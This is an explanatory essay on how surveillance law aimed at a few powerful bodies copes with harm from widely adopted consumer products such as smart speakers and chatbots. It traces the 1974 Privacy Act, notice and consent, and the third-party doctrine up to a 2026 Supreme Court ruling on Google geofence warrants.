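# Oversight aimed at one feared actor, and harms that come from many willing users: surveillance and AI

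## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Most surveillance laws target a small number of powerful bodies, such as police forces, intelligence agencies and the keepers of large databases. Some newer AI laws similarly put duties on the few companies that train the most capable models. But much of today's surveillance runs through products that ordinary people buy and install themselves, and AI is spreading in a similar way. The question is how well rules written for a few powerful bodies can address harm that starts in millions of separate purchases.

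### From the bugged olive to the smart speaker

In 1965 the private investigator Harold Lipset brought a martini to his testimony before a US Senate subcommittee. Its fake olive held a tiny recorder, and the toothpick was the antenna. Near the end of his testimony, Lipset played the senators a recording of his own opening statement. The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?*, a review of the historian Brian Hochman's book *The Listeners*, says the lawmakers were shocked. Today many Americans buy microphones for their own homes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 35% had a smart speaker, 18% had a doorbell that uses AI and 49% used chatbots. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*, Hochman called smart speakers "essentially wiretaps" and said they succeeded because they get people what they want, and people like that.

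It would be convenient if the buyers were simply the people who don't worry. They aren't, or not all of them. In the same survey 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Since 49 and 71 add up to 120, at least a fifth of American adults must both use chatbots and expect AI to make their data less safe. (For smart speakers the same sum guarantees an overlap of only about 6%.)

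In the 1950s, Hochman says, people worried mostly about private wiretapping, which also complicates the story that the public feared the state and then let companies in. By his account in *The Listeners*, the "private ears" that jealous spouses hired in New York tapped more lines than the police did. The New Republic, reviewing the same book, also attributes most early wiretapping to private actors. A 1968 federal law banned private tapping and allowed the police to tap with a warrant. Hochman dates the present fear of government listening to Watergate, the scandal that brought down President Nixon. Even then, The Nation reports, nearly 70% of Americans in 1974 accepted electronic surveillance by police with a proper warrant, up from 46% in the late 1960s, though the figures come from different polls and the wording may account for some of the rise.

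People may have been troubled more by unauthorised listening than by state listening as such. A speaker bought from a shop doesn't feel unauthorised, because its owner gave permission. This partly explains why people buy one, but it doesn't answer Hochman's next question, which was where else the data will go.

### Central actors, scattered users and the firms between them

*Central-actor rules* are laws and oversight written to restrain one or a few powerful bodies. The Privacy Act of 1974, which covers only government agencies' records, is an example. *Dispersed adoption* means that many people or households choose to use a product for their own reasons, with no common plan. An *intermediary* is a company or service that stands between those users and the harm, and that the law can reach. A company that makes smart speakers is an example, because a government can fine it but cannot inspect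 the millions of living rooms where people use them.

Much of this discussion relies on a distinction that the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain drew in *Meeting the Risks of Generativity* (2008). (Generativity is his word for a technology's openness to uses that its makers never planned.) He used the term Privacy 1.0 for the problem of government and corporate databases. Its remedies go back to 1973, when an expert panel reported to the US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare on computers and privacy. The panel recommended that no record system's existence be secret, and that people be able to learn what their records contain, correct them, and prevent their reuse for a new purpose without consent. It also wanted the organisation holding the data to be responsible for its reliability and to guard against misuse. These remedies all assume that an identifiable organisation holds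 the records.

Privacy 2.0 arises when the "similar but uncoordinated actions of individuals" combine over the network. In Zittrain's main example, tourists take pictures in a city street and put them online, and their cameras stamp each picture with the time and place. Friends tag a few of the faces by name. Face-recognition software then labels the same faces in everybody else's pictures, including those of people in the background. Anyone can then search the combined collection to find out who stood near the entrance of the local Planned Parenthood clinic in the past six months, even though no agency put up a camera for that purpose and no photographer did anything unusual.

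Zittrain's main reason for not applying the 1973 code to the tourists is that paperwork an established firm can handle would overwhelm a private person, so past some point the duty to comply amounts to a ban. He adds that "these databases are ours," so forcing a citizen to disclose what she holds on her friends could itself be an intrusive search. A right to see and correct one's record is also hard to use when the record is scattered in fragments across millions of people's devices and keeps changing. In a March 2008 interview with Big Think, he considered other possible laws (banning taking pictures, banning identifying the people in them, or allowing identification only for certain purposes) and saw all sorts of drawbacks.

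A New York case illustrates the mismatch. In early 2007 a federal court held that routine police videotaping of public events violated the settlement of a lawsuit over police surveillance. The court saw a "quantum difference" between a police officer with a camera and a little old lady from Dubuque with one. The ruling restricted only the police, and Zittrain argued that this restriction loses most of its effect once large numbers of private citizens film and share nearly everything.

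But his argument has a weakness. The tourists' pictures become searchable because they sit on a few photo-sharing sites and a few search engines index them, and Zittrain says that these indices provide the engines for the invasion of privacy. His favourite model for a remedy also relies on search engines. In the early 1990s a group of programmers agreed on robots.txt, a small file in which a website's owner can ask search engines to leave certain pages alone. No law enforced it, yet by 2008 every major search engine followed it. Persuading a few search engine companies is much easier than persuading everyone with a camera phone. Even when users are uncoordinated, one company may own the service they all depend on, and this has to be checked case by case.

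### A watcher without malice, and a subject who doesn't mind

Before Zittrain, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2004) argued in *The Digital Person* that Big Brother was an incomplete way to understand databases. Judges, journalists and academics tended to describe privacy problems by comparing them to Big Brother, the regime in George Orwell's *1984* that watches people in their homes through telescreens without letting them know when. Big Brother wants obedience, and gets much of it from people's fear that someone may be watching. Marketers want to sell things and have little interest in any one person's secrets, and most of what they hold is mundane information such as marital status, hobbies and occupation.

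Solove preferred Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Joseph K. learns that he is under arrest but never learns why. A court has a dossier on him that he can neither see nor answer. In the comparable world of commercial databases, Solove found thoughtless decisions by low-level staff, rigid routines and indifference to the person on file, but "no diabolical motive". Both images can be true at once. Solove cites a study by the political scientist John Gilliom, who described American welfare recipients living under both constant observation and a highly inflexible bureaucracy.

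Solove's comparison to Kafka's court removes the malice but keeps a central record-keeper, because the court is still an institution. Zittrain made roughly this complaint when he said that Solove had written about dossiers that businesses and governments compile. The tourists show that harm can arise without a central record-keeper collecting anything.

Another assumption is that the watched person would rather not be watched. Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy*, emphasize how readily Kafka's characters submit. They write that many people "eagerly sign up" for surveillance, and that people who get control over their data tend to give it right back. Fiction is not evidence of how real people behave, but Solove and Hartzog also cite psychological research, including work by Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues in which many people who voiced the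 highest concern about privacy still revealed personal information online. Zittrain had noticed a similar pattern among young people, who were keen to share online yet more worried than their elders about government surveillance.

Solove and Hartzog criticise *notice and consent*, the approach that permits data collection once the collector has told a person about it and the person has agreed. They would rather the law limit what organisations may collect and do, whatever the individual has accepted. They start from users' willingness and end up wanting more rules on powerful organisations, which is a reason to doubt that willing users make such rules irrelevant.

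### Four routes to harm

Dispersed adoption can do harm in at least four ways, and an everyday example will do for each.

- *User harm* falls on the person who chose the product. A student posts photographs of a drunken party and loses a job offer over them three years later.
- *Bystander harm* falls on people who did not choose it. A passenger films a stranger's quarrel on the bus, and by evening the stranger's employer has seen it.
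- *Pooling* occurs when small contributions from many users form a store of data or capability that someone powerful can then use. Hundreds of spectators post clips of a march, and the police search all of them for one face.
- *Pressure to join* is what makes a choice stop being free because refusing it has become costly or suspicious. A shopper without the supermarket's loyalty card pays more for the same loaf.

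Zittrain recounts a real case in which a passenger on a South Korean subway photographed a woman who refused to clean up after her dog. Strangers identified her, and the intense criticism that followed apparently drove her from her job. He also imagined a service that rates the people in a café for one another's benefit. It would create pressure to join, because anyone who stayed out would look as suspect as a brand-new seller on eBay. Pooling is close to what Solove calls the aggregation effect, in which scraps of data that are harmless one at a time add up to a portrait of one person. Pooling differs in that it draws on many people, some of whom may never appear in the pool themselves.

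The routes are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A clear warning might help the student but not the stranger on the bus, whom nobody asked for consent. Asking each spectator for consent does little about pooling, since every clip is innocuous by itself and every spectator would say yes. A shopper who signs up to avoid the higher price has consented, but her consent is weak evidence of what she wants. Pooling also involves the central actor, because the clips of the march are of little use for tracking anyone until somebody with power searches them. A rule on the police can still restrict that search.

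### What it would take to show that the rules fail

The claim that central-actor rules fail against dispersed adoption has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the rules may work as intended and still not address harm that comes from elsewhere. One clear case of serious harm outside the rules is enough to establish this. The strong version is that the rules fail outright, or that they distract lawmakers and the public from a comparable or greater harm. This requires much more evidence, either that the rules did not restrain even the body they named or that somebody would have dealt with the dispersed harm sooner without them.

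The 1968 wiretap law is a reason not to assume the strong claim. Congress covered both police and private wiretapping in one statute, so attention to one did not prevent attention to the other. Still, private wiretapping was easier to legislate against than a smart speaker would be, because the people being recorded had not bought the device themselves.

"Comparable harm" has to cover at least how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Harm by the state is usually far more severe. The New Republic recalls that the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's phones in 1963, and a government that listens can also arrest, which a neighbour with a camera cannot. Products often affect more people. Loyalty-card pricing, for example, touches millions and costs each of them very little. Reversibility varies from case to case. Zittrain tells of a Tennessee county that put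 a live webcam in its jail, where viewers used it to make crank calls to the jailors at key moments. The webcam came down, which was possible because one authority controlled it. He also tells of a Canadian teenager who filmed himself playing at *Star Wars* with a golf ball retriever. Someone found the tape and shared it, and by 2006 it had an estimated nine hundred million views and could not be withdrawn. These measures can't be converted into one another. A million small overcharges hardly add up to one wrongful imprisonment, so anyone who calls two harms comparable should say on which measure.

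Four questions then allow a fair comparison between cases as far apart as a government data centre and a chatbot companion:

1. Whom did the rules have in view?
2. By which route did the harm arise?
3. Was there an intermediary that the law could reach?
4. What did the remedy change in practice?

The last one, what changed, is easy to skip, but a law can pass, and companies can obey it, without making anybody safer. Zittrain described an example in 2008, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. Its rules were aimed at operators of websites that knowingly collect data from children under thirteen. The harm was user harm, to children who give away details without the judgment to know when they shouldn't. The website was the intermediary, and the law reached it by requiring a parent's consent. The change was that most big sites began asking visitors to confirm that they were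 over thirteen, and children quickly learned to say that they were.

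## The National Data Center and the Privacy Act of 1974

The Privacy Act of 1974 came at the end of a nine-year argument over how much information about citizens the US government should keep on its computers. It binds federal agencies but not private companies, and several historians trace the size of today's data companies partly to that omission. They disagree about its cause. In one account, Congress was so afraid of the state that it overlooked business. In another, plenty of people wanted limits on business too, but Congress gave in to business. The focus on one feared actor did real damage if the first account is right, but was mostly not to blame if the second is.

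### A filing system for economists

The idea of a National Data Center came from researchers who wanted better statistics. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reconstructs the episode largely from government archives. In April 1965 a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on some 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers had trouble finding out what data existed. The committee wanted one centre to preserve the data and open them to research.

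The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that later became the Office of Management and Budget, hired a consultant named Edgar Dunn to study the proposed data centre. Dunn argued that storing tapes in one place would achieve little, because the value lay in linking one agency's records with another's. A task force under the economist Carl Kaysen endorsed the centre in October 1966, adding that it would save money and mean fewer forms for people to fill in. Neither Dunn nor the task force proposed to keep files on suspects, but linking records from different agencies, whatever the purpose, is also how one would build a dossier on a person.

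In July 1966 a House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, chaired by Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, called supporters of the National Data Center to testify, and they could not explain how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Gallagher accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" over the years. The author Vance Packard guessed that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency", which is closer to Solove's Kafka than to Orwell. One newspaper headline read "A Giant Peeping Tom". Dunn wrote in a memo that he hadn't "the foggiest idea what kicked it off", though he later called his scant treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

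The Bureau then gradually gave up the plan. In early 1967 its director agreed that the centre would hold only statistical summaries and sample data, so it would never contain a record on everyone. Staff drafted a bill, but nobody introduced it. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970, Kraus found, the office had stopped working on it. Lawrence Cappello writes in *These Machines Know Too Damn Much* that the Senate rejected the proposal, but Kraus's evidence indicates that the Senate never had a bill to consider.

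Meanwhile, the agencies kept their files. A Senate survey begun in 1966 found that federal agencies held more than three billion records on individuals, and the senators judged much of the information irrelevant. In 1968 a writer for *Look* magazine pointed out that agencies able to match each other's records already had, in effect, a data centre, even if nobody built one.

### From a code for everyone to an act for agencies

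The next proposal was much broader. It came from the 1973 expert panel whose principles Zittrain later used to define Privacy 1.0, generally called the HEW committee after the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The committee wanted an enforceable code of fair information practice for all automated personal data systems, public and private. Breaking a safeguard would bring civil and criminal penalties, and individuals could sue, alone or as a class, for damages and lawyers' fees. The committee had also noticed the pressure to join described in section 1. People often had to "surrender some of that control or forego the services" that an organisation offered.

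Senator Sam Ervin's privacy bill, S. 3418, at first followed this advice. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) records that the original version covered every governmental and private organisation with a personal information system, under a federal board that could investigate violations and order them to stop. At the hearings in June 1974 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued for keeping this coverage. Its representative pointed out that the five largest retail credit companies had files on 54 million people, and that a bureau in Greenwich, Connecticut, held medical information on 13 million Americans for the use of life insurers. Banks were also letting investigators look through customers' records without a subpoena. (Two years later the Supreme Court held, under what lawyers call the third-party doctrine, that a bank's customers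 have no constitutional privacy in such records.)

Businesses opposed the wider bill and complained of the cost. A life insurance association representing 367 companies, quoted by Cappello, called the effects "not only unfair, but unworkable". A group of 260 publishers feared it would hurt mail-order book clubs. Some privacy experts also had doubts. Alan Westin, then probably the best-known of them, thought it impractical and even dangerous to register "tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind". He preferred voluntary codes for companies and a national commission to study their practices.

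In September the committee limited the bill to federal agencies and the systems they funded or contracted for, removed the board's power to give orders, and asked for a study of everyone else. It said it lacked the time and investigators to build a full hearing record on private companies. In November Edmund Muskie (1974), one of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate of "considerable pressures" to extend it to the states and the private sector. In response, he offered an amendment, which he called very modest, to help states draft their own privacy laws.

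According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress passed the Act in "great haste" in the last week of the session, and committee staff reconciled the House and Senate bills without a formal conference. The compromise with President Ford's White House replaced the permanent commission the Senate had wanted with a temporary study commission.

The Act requires an agency to publish a description of each system of records it keeps on people. The agency may hold only information that is relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose, and with some exceptions it may not record how people use their First Amendment rights. Citizens can see their files, ask for corrections and go to court if the agency refuses. Disclosing a record requires the person's written consent, with broad exceptions. The best known, "routine use", lets an agency share records for a purpose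 compatible with the one it collected them for, as long as it has published its intention to do so.

Congress had good reason to begin with the government, whose abuses were worse than any credit bureau's. Army agents had photographed and tape-recorded dissenters in churches and classrooms, and the Army had entered them in at least four computers, sorted by belief, membership or address. The Watergate investigation had just uncovered enemies lists and the misuse of government files against political opponents.

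But the Act restrained the government less than its sponsors hoped. Cappello recounts that in the 1980s, agencies checked millions of names and Social Security numbers against one another's records to look for welfare fraud. They caught real cheats, and hundreds of prosecutions followed. They also confused one person with another, and some people lost jobs or benefits or were wrongly arrested. Cappello concludes that the country now had, in effect, the national database that Congress had refused twenty years earlier.

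Agencies also turned to private companies for data. In *Testimony of Peter Swire*, Swire told two House subcommittees that the government itself built the most important databases it used in 1974, while private companies now assemble a far greater share of them. A rule limiting what an agency may collect does little to restrict its purchases from these companies.

### Did Congress look the wrong way?

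In *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, Jennifer Holt calls the defeat of the data centre a pyrrhic victory. She argues that fear of a central state database "blinded legislators" to the dangers of leaving the data with companies, and that corporations then filled the vacuum. Holt made the same case earlier in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, though she doesn't think government control would have been better. She draws on the historian Margaret O'Mara, who wrote that the choice to regulate government but not private industry enabled today's technology giants to grow so large. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, also describe a vacuum left by the missing state programme.

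The claim that the data centre's absence left a vacuum is the weakest part of this argument. The centre would have kept statistics for researchers rather than telling department stores whether to give customers credit, so its absence can't have created the market for companies that did. Those companies also came first. Josh Lauer's *Database Panic* describes how the first computerised credit bureau opened in Los Angeles in 1965, the year before the hearings, and set off a race among its rivals to catch up.

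Congress did notice the credit bureaus. Lauer considers their files the more startling discovery of the data centre hearings. In March 1968 a House subcommittee took evidence on the whole industry, and two months later Gallagher's own privacy subcommittee held a hearing on a single company. The House Committee on Government Operations published these hearings as *Commercial credit bureaus* (1968) and *Retail Credit Co. of Atlanta, Ga* (1968). In 1969 the CBS reporter Mike Wallace printed letterhead for an invented company and asked twenty credit bureaus for reports on people he had picked at random from the phone book. Ten bureaus sent full reports. In 1970, four years before the Privacy Act, Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulated a private industry and which Cappello calls the country's first information privacy law.

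Dispersed adoption contributed a good deal to these files. By the early 1970s American consumers owed more than $51 billion, almost ten times as much as at the end of the Second World War, and each application for a card or a loan gave lenders something to record and exchange. Gerald Ford, while vice-president, attributed the collecting partly to people's demands for "instant credit and instant services". This was pooling through an intermediary, the credit bureau, which the law was able to regulate.

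### Or did the other side win?

*Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) uses archives and oral history to argue that early demands for limits on business were defeated. In 1968 the ACLU's director called for regulating private as well as government data gathering. At the same symposium, the law professor Arthur Miller said that "we need controls on input", meaning limits on what anyone may collect in the first place. In 1971 a group of computer workers called Computer People for Peace asked Congress to forbid anyone, public or private, from denying people a service because they refused to hand over personal data. That ban would have directly addressed the pressure to join, and few later proposals have been as blunt.

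Ozer gives several reasons for the defeat. The politics of crime, and then the War on Drugs, turned civil rights and privacy groups towards fighting new police powers. Westin had warned against surveillance in 1967, but by 1972 he was promoting a balance between privacy and society's "need for data", with fair procedures instead of limits on collection. Willis Ware, the RAND Corporation engineer who chaired the HEW committee, steered it towards solutions that "could be accepted by the real world".

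Ozer has a stake in this history. She spent years running the technology programme of the ACLU's Northern California branch, and the ACLU is one of the losers in her account. Some of her evidence also does not fully support her conclusion. She describes political energy for strong privacy law, but the 1971 figure she cites shows that only about a third of Americans were concerned about invasions of privacy. She also concedes that the transcripts of the HEW committee's last meetings are missing, so its reasons for settling on procedural safeguards are unclear.

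Still, the history of the bill fits her account better than Holt's. Lawmakers wrote private companies into the first draft, listened to their objections and then took them out, so they had not overlooked these companies. The committee's excuse, that it lacked a hearing record, isn't fully convincing. Its own report lists earlier hearings on insurers' data banks and credit reporting abuses, as well as a National Academy of Sciences study, directed by Westin, that covered private industry.

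If the only obstacle was that nobody had studied private companies properly, it disappeared in 1977, when the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which the Act had set up to study them, finished its work. Ozer is scornful of the result, noting that the seven commissioners were all men, mostly politicians and people with business ties (one was president of the insurer Aetna), and saying that they recommended no meaningful protection against private companies. That last claim goes too far, because according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the commission asked for legislation to apply fair information principles to consumer credit, banking, insurance and medical care.

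Congress now had the study it had said it needed and a recommendation to act, so ignorance can't explain its limited response. The following year it passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which restricts the *government's* access to bank records. It did not pass a general federal privacy law for medical records until 1996.

A weaker version of Holt's argument still holds. Years of attention to federal data banks, including a four-year Senate survey, had produced a detailed case against the government, and Watergate brought the votes to act on it. When time ran short, the part of the bill covering government was ready and had few open opponents, while the part covering business had powerful opponents and less evidence behind it. Fear of the state probably helped decide which part Congress saved, though it did not lead Congress to overlook the companies.

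### Places where the law did cover companies

California's experience is imperfect evidence against the idea that leaving private companies out of the 1974 Act allowed the data giants to grow. In November 1972, the state's voters added a right to privacy to its constitution, with 62.9% in favour. The ballot argument promised protection against both "government and business interests" that stockpile unnecessary information. Google and Facebook still grew up in California, but by then the right had lost much of its force. In a 1994 case about drug testing of college athletes, the state's supreme court made it much harder for people to sue private organisations over privacy, as Ozer describes.

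The United States has one privacy law for credit and another for health. Cappello contrasts this patchwork with the "omnibus" laws of other advanced democracies, which apply the same rules to every industry. West Germany had such a law in the 1970s, and it covered companies as well as public offices.

Germans had more reason than Americans to fear state registers, and their most famous privacy judgment was about the state. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a national census law. It derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide who learns what about them and how it is used. The judges objected particularly to passing census answers to other authorities for administrative use, which is close to what Gallagher had feared from the data centre. West Germany therefore had both a strong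 fear of the state and a law that covered companies, which is evidence against the view that this fear by itself makes people overlook business.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, continued this approach. It binds companies and most public bodies but exempts purely household activities. Europeans can demand a copy of the data a company holds on them and often have it deleted, and regulators can impose large fines. The United States has no comparable general federal law. Yet the same American companies dominate search and social media in both places, and most Europeans encounter the GDPR day to day through banners asking them to accept cookies.

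This comparison doesn't show that the GDPR failed, because it can't measure how much more data the companies would hold without the law. It does count against O'Mara's strong claim that sparing private industry made the giants possible, because they became giants in Europe too. But the companies were already large when they arrived in Europe. An American law that covered business in 1974 would have applied to them from their first day, and neither California nor Europe can show what effect that would have had.

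### How notice and consent became the default

The banner resembles some American privacy measures. The HEW committee admitted that its principles did not limit what an organisation could collect. One member, Juan Anglero of Puerto Rico, had suggested simply recommending that organisations not have so much information, and Miller had worried that the burden of protecting privacy fell more heavily on people who were in no position to refuse. By May 1972 the committee had also heard that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which relied on notice and disclosure, was failing to protect people.

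In 1974 the Senate committee saw the same weakness in people's dealings with government. It wrote that a right to see and challenge one's file was not enough, since it would "pit the individual against government" with only as much power as his money and persistence gave him. The Privacy Act therefore also restricts what agencies may collect. Most private companies faced no such restriction. For them, roughly the least burdensome part of the 1973 code survived, which was giving people notice and treating their continued use as consent.

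On the early web this took the form of the privacy policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, at first left the matter largely to the industry. In 2000 it found that self-regulation fell "far short" and asked Congress for a law on online privacy. By the end of 2001 it had dropped the request. Ozer says the September 11 attacks derailed efforts to strengthen privacy law. A new administration had also taken office in January 2001, and the two causes are hard to separate.

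What remained puts most of the work on the user. Suppose someone uses two hundred websites and apps in a year, and each policy takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take about 33 hours, most of a working week. She could still only accept each policy or go without the service, though the HEW committee had thought that both sides of such a bargain "should participate in setting the terms".

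The FTC can act against a company that breaks the promises in its own policy, but this gives the company a reason to promise little.

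## Phone location records and the rule on voluntary disclosure

Notice and consent has a counterpart in American constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a warrant from a judge to search for evidence. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people who give information to a company lose this protection for it, which left much of what people did as customers unprotected. The Court narrowed this exception considerably in two cases about phone location, in 2018 and 2026.

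### From bank slips to phone masts

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan traced the exception to two earlier Supreme Court cases. In the first, *United States v. Miller* (1976), the bank-records decision mentioned in section 2, investigators had obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had "voluntarily conveyed" this information to the bank and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled, because the subscriber had conveyed them to the phone company. These decisions established the third-party doctrine.

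The doctrine depends on customers having shared their information "voluntarily". Living without a bank account or a telephone was already difficult in the 1970s, so some of these customers faced the pressure to join described in section 1, but the doctrine made no exception for them.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first big exception to the rule. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores suspected Timothy Carpenter and, without a warrant, obtained records of the masts his phone had connected to. The records showed his location about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining them was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people don't really "share" them, since phones produce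 them automatically and modern life is hardly possible without a phone.

The majority did not overrule *Miller* and *Smith*, and it declined to say whether police needed a warrant for less than seven days of records. It dealt only with data that a phone produces whatever its owner does, which left open whether the same rule would apply when the owner had switched the tracking on.

### Nineteen phones near a credit union

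On 20 May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Camera footage and witnesses indicated that he was talking on a mobile phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. In June they obtained a *geofence warrant*. Police ordinarily request the location records of a particular person, but with a geofence warrant they name a place and a time, and a company tells them whose phones were there.

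The company was Google, and the records came from an optional service called Location History, which more than 500 million people worldwide had turned on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, even when its owner wasn't using a Google app. Users got a map of everywhere they had been, and Google could use the data to target advertisements at them. Google kept all the data in one repository on its own servers, so users who each wanted a travel diary had together supplied a pooled record that police could search for anyone near a crime.

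The geofence in Midlothian was a circle with a radius of 150 metres, which also took in a church. The search followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement officials:

1. Google gave the police the locations, without names, of 19 users who were inside the circle during the hour around the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of the 19. Google supplied two hours of movements for each, this time outside the circle as well as inside it.
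3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. A magistrate had approved the whole procedure beforehand, but the warrant contained almost no guidance on how officers should choose whom to look at more closely. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that the officers first asked for additional data on all 19 people, and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine traces they then received led to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

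The method appears to have found the robber. Chatrie pleaded guilty, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the evidence Chatrie wanted excluded could include a matching gun, a confession, and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank teller. Police adopted the technique quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. Kagan noted some uncertainty about how often these warrants work.

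The lower courts disagreed about the case. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, then held that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed his data to Google. When the full appeals court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search and upheld the result in a single sentence.

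### Whether turning it on was a choice

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome for different reasons.

The government argued first that two hours of data were too little to count. Kagan answered that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that a time limit means little when police can choose any two hours from a complete record.

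The government also argued that Location History was voluntary, unlike a phone's contact with a mast. People had to turn it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government on this point. Chief Justice John Roberts seemed interested too. He asked at the April hearing why people should expect privacy in data they were already sharing with companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Roberts questions ‘expectation of privacy’ for voluntarily shared location data* (2026), but he joined Kagan's opinion two months later.

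Part of Kagan's reply concerned how Google had obtained its users' agreement. Google prompted them when they opened an account and again when they set up an app, and it warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. The prompt left out how often and how precisely Google would record their location, and that the police might obtain the records.

She went on to argue that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email and saving a photograph, requires them to turn something on or hand something over. "The point of carrying smartphones is to use what is on them," she wrote. Without this argument, a company could have restored the third-party doctrine by writing a more honest prompt. She also doubted that any court could say how popular a service must become before using it stops being a choice. The government's lawyer had suggested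 that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders had signed up. On her reasoning, people can freely choose a product and still keep their constitutional protection against the state. This departs sharply from *Miller*, and from the idea that agreeing to one use of data means accepting whatever follows.

Alito's dissent is strongest on bank records. Card payments are now about as hard to avoid as phones, and records of them can show which clinic a person visited or which political group she gave money to. Yet under *Miller*, which is still good law, the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant for those records. Kagan answered, drawing on *Carpenter*, that bank records are a much more limited kind of information, which was more plausible for the paper cheques of 1976. Alito also pointed out that most of Google's account holders managed without Location History, and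 that Google's terms told users it might share their data with law enforcement.

Gorsuch also found the distinction between location records and bank records hard to defend, but drew the opposite conclusion. He would have abandoned the third-party doctrine and treated the records as Chatrie's property. In its agreement, Google called them "your" information and let him edit, export or delete them. Gorsuch compared this to a driver who hands his keys to a valet but still owns the car.

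The justices left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional, because officers rather than a magistrate decided whose data to open. By October the Fourth Circuit had set the case for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing from the ruling, because the good-faith exception will almost certainly keep the evidence admissible, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The article also notes that it is still unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all.

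### What Google had already changed

By the time the Court ruled, the procedure used in Midlothian no longer worked. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. The feature is now called Timeline, and Google says it is off by default. When it is on, the phone still regularly saves its precise location, even when no Google app is in use. Alito considered Google's change a reason for the Court not to hear the case.

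Google's move did more for its users than the ruling did. The *Chatrie* decision lets police search a store of everyone's movements if a judge approves, but Google has broken up that store, so even a valid geofence warrant now yields no data. This protects users without requiring them to go to court, read a policy or even know that geofence warrants exist. Police can still get a warrant to search a suspect's phone, but they have to identify the suspect first. The drawback is that they might never have found Chatrie under the new design.

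The ruling, however, applies to more companies than Google. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, although the Fourth Circuit's chief judge wrote in 2025 that Google was the only company known to have complied. Many other apps collect location data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice describes collecting precise locations but sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. Police will now normally need a warrant to demand those records. The decision could also matter in older cases, according to The Record. Google could move the data back to its servers at any time, but only the Court or a constitutional amendment could undo the ruling.

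The two events were also connected. Google changed its design after years of fighting over these warrants in court, and it might have kept the old design longer without that fight. In its brief, it called the warrants a violation of people's rights. It also had practical reasons to want them to stop, since it was receiving more than 11,000 of them in a year.

Police have other ways to search first and find a suspect afterwards. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes "tower dumps", in which a phone company must list every device that connected to a particular mast during a set period, as well as warrants to identify everyone who typed a certain search term and attempts to search people's chatbot prompts. *Chatrie* will probably influence how courts treat all of these, because in each case the government compels a company to hand over data. It may have much less effect when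 the company is willing to sell the data.

### Buying the records instead

Weather, fitness and fast-food apps can all use a phone's location. Some of the data that apps and advertisers collect reaches *data brokers*, companies that trade in personal information and whose customers include the government. In a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026) for 16 April, the speaker said that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had confirmed a few weeks earlier that the bureau buys Americans' location data. The speaker added that the immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can buy it too. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* also names the Secret Service and the Internal Revenue Service as past buyers.

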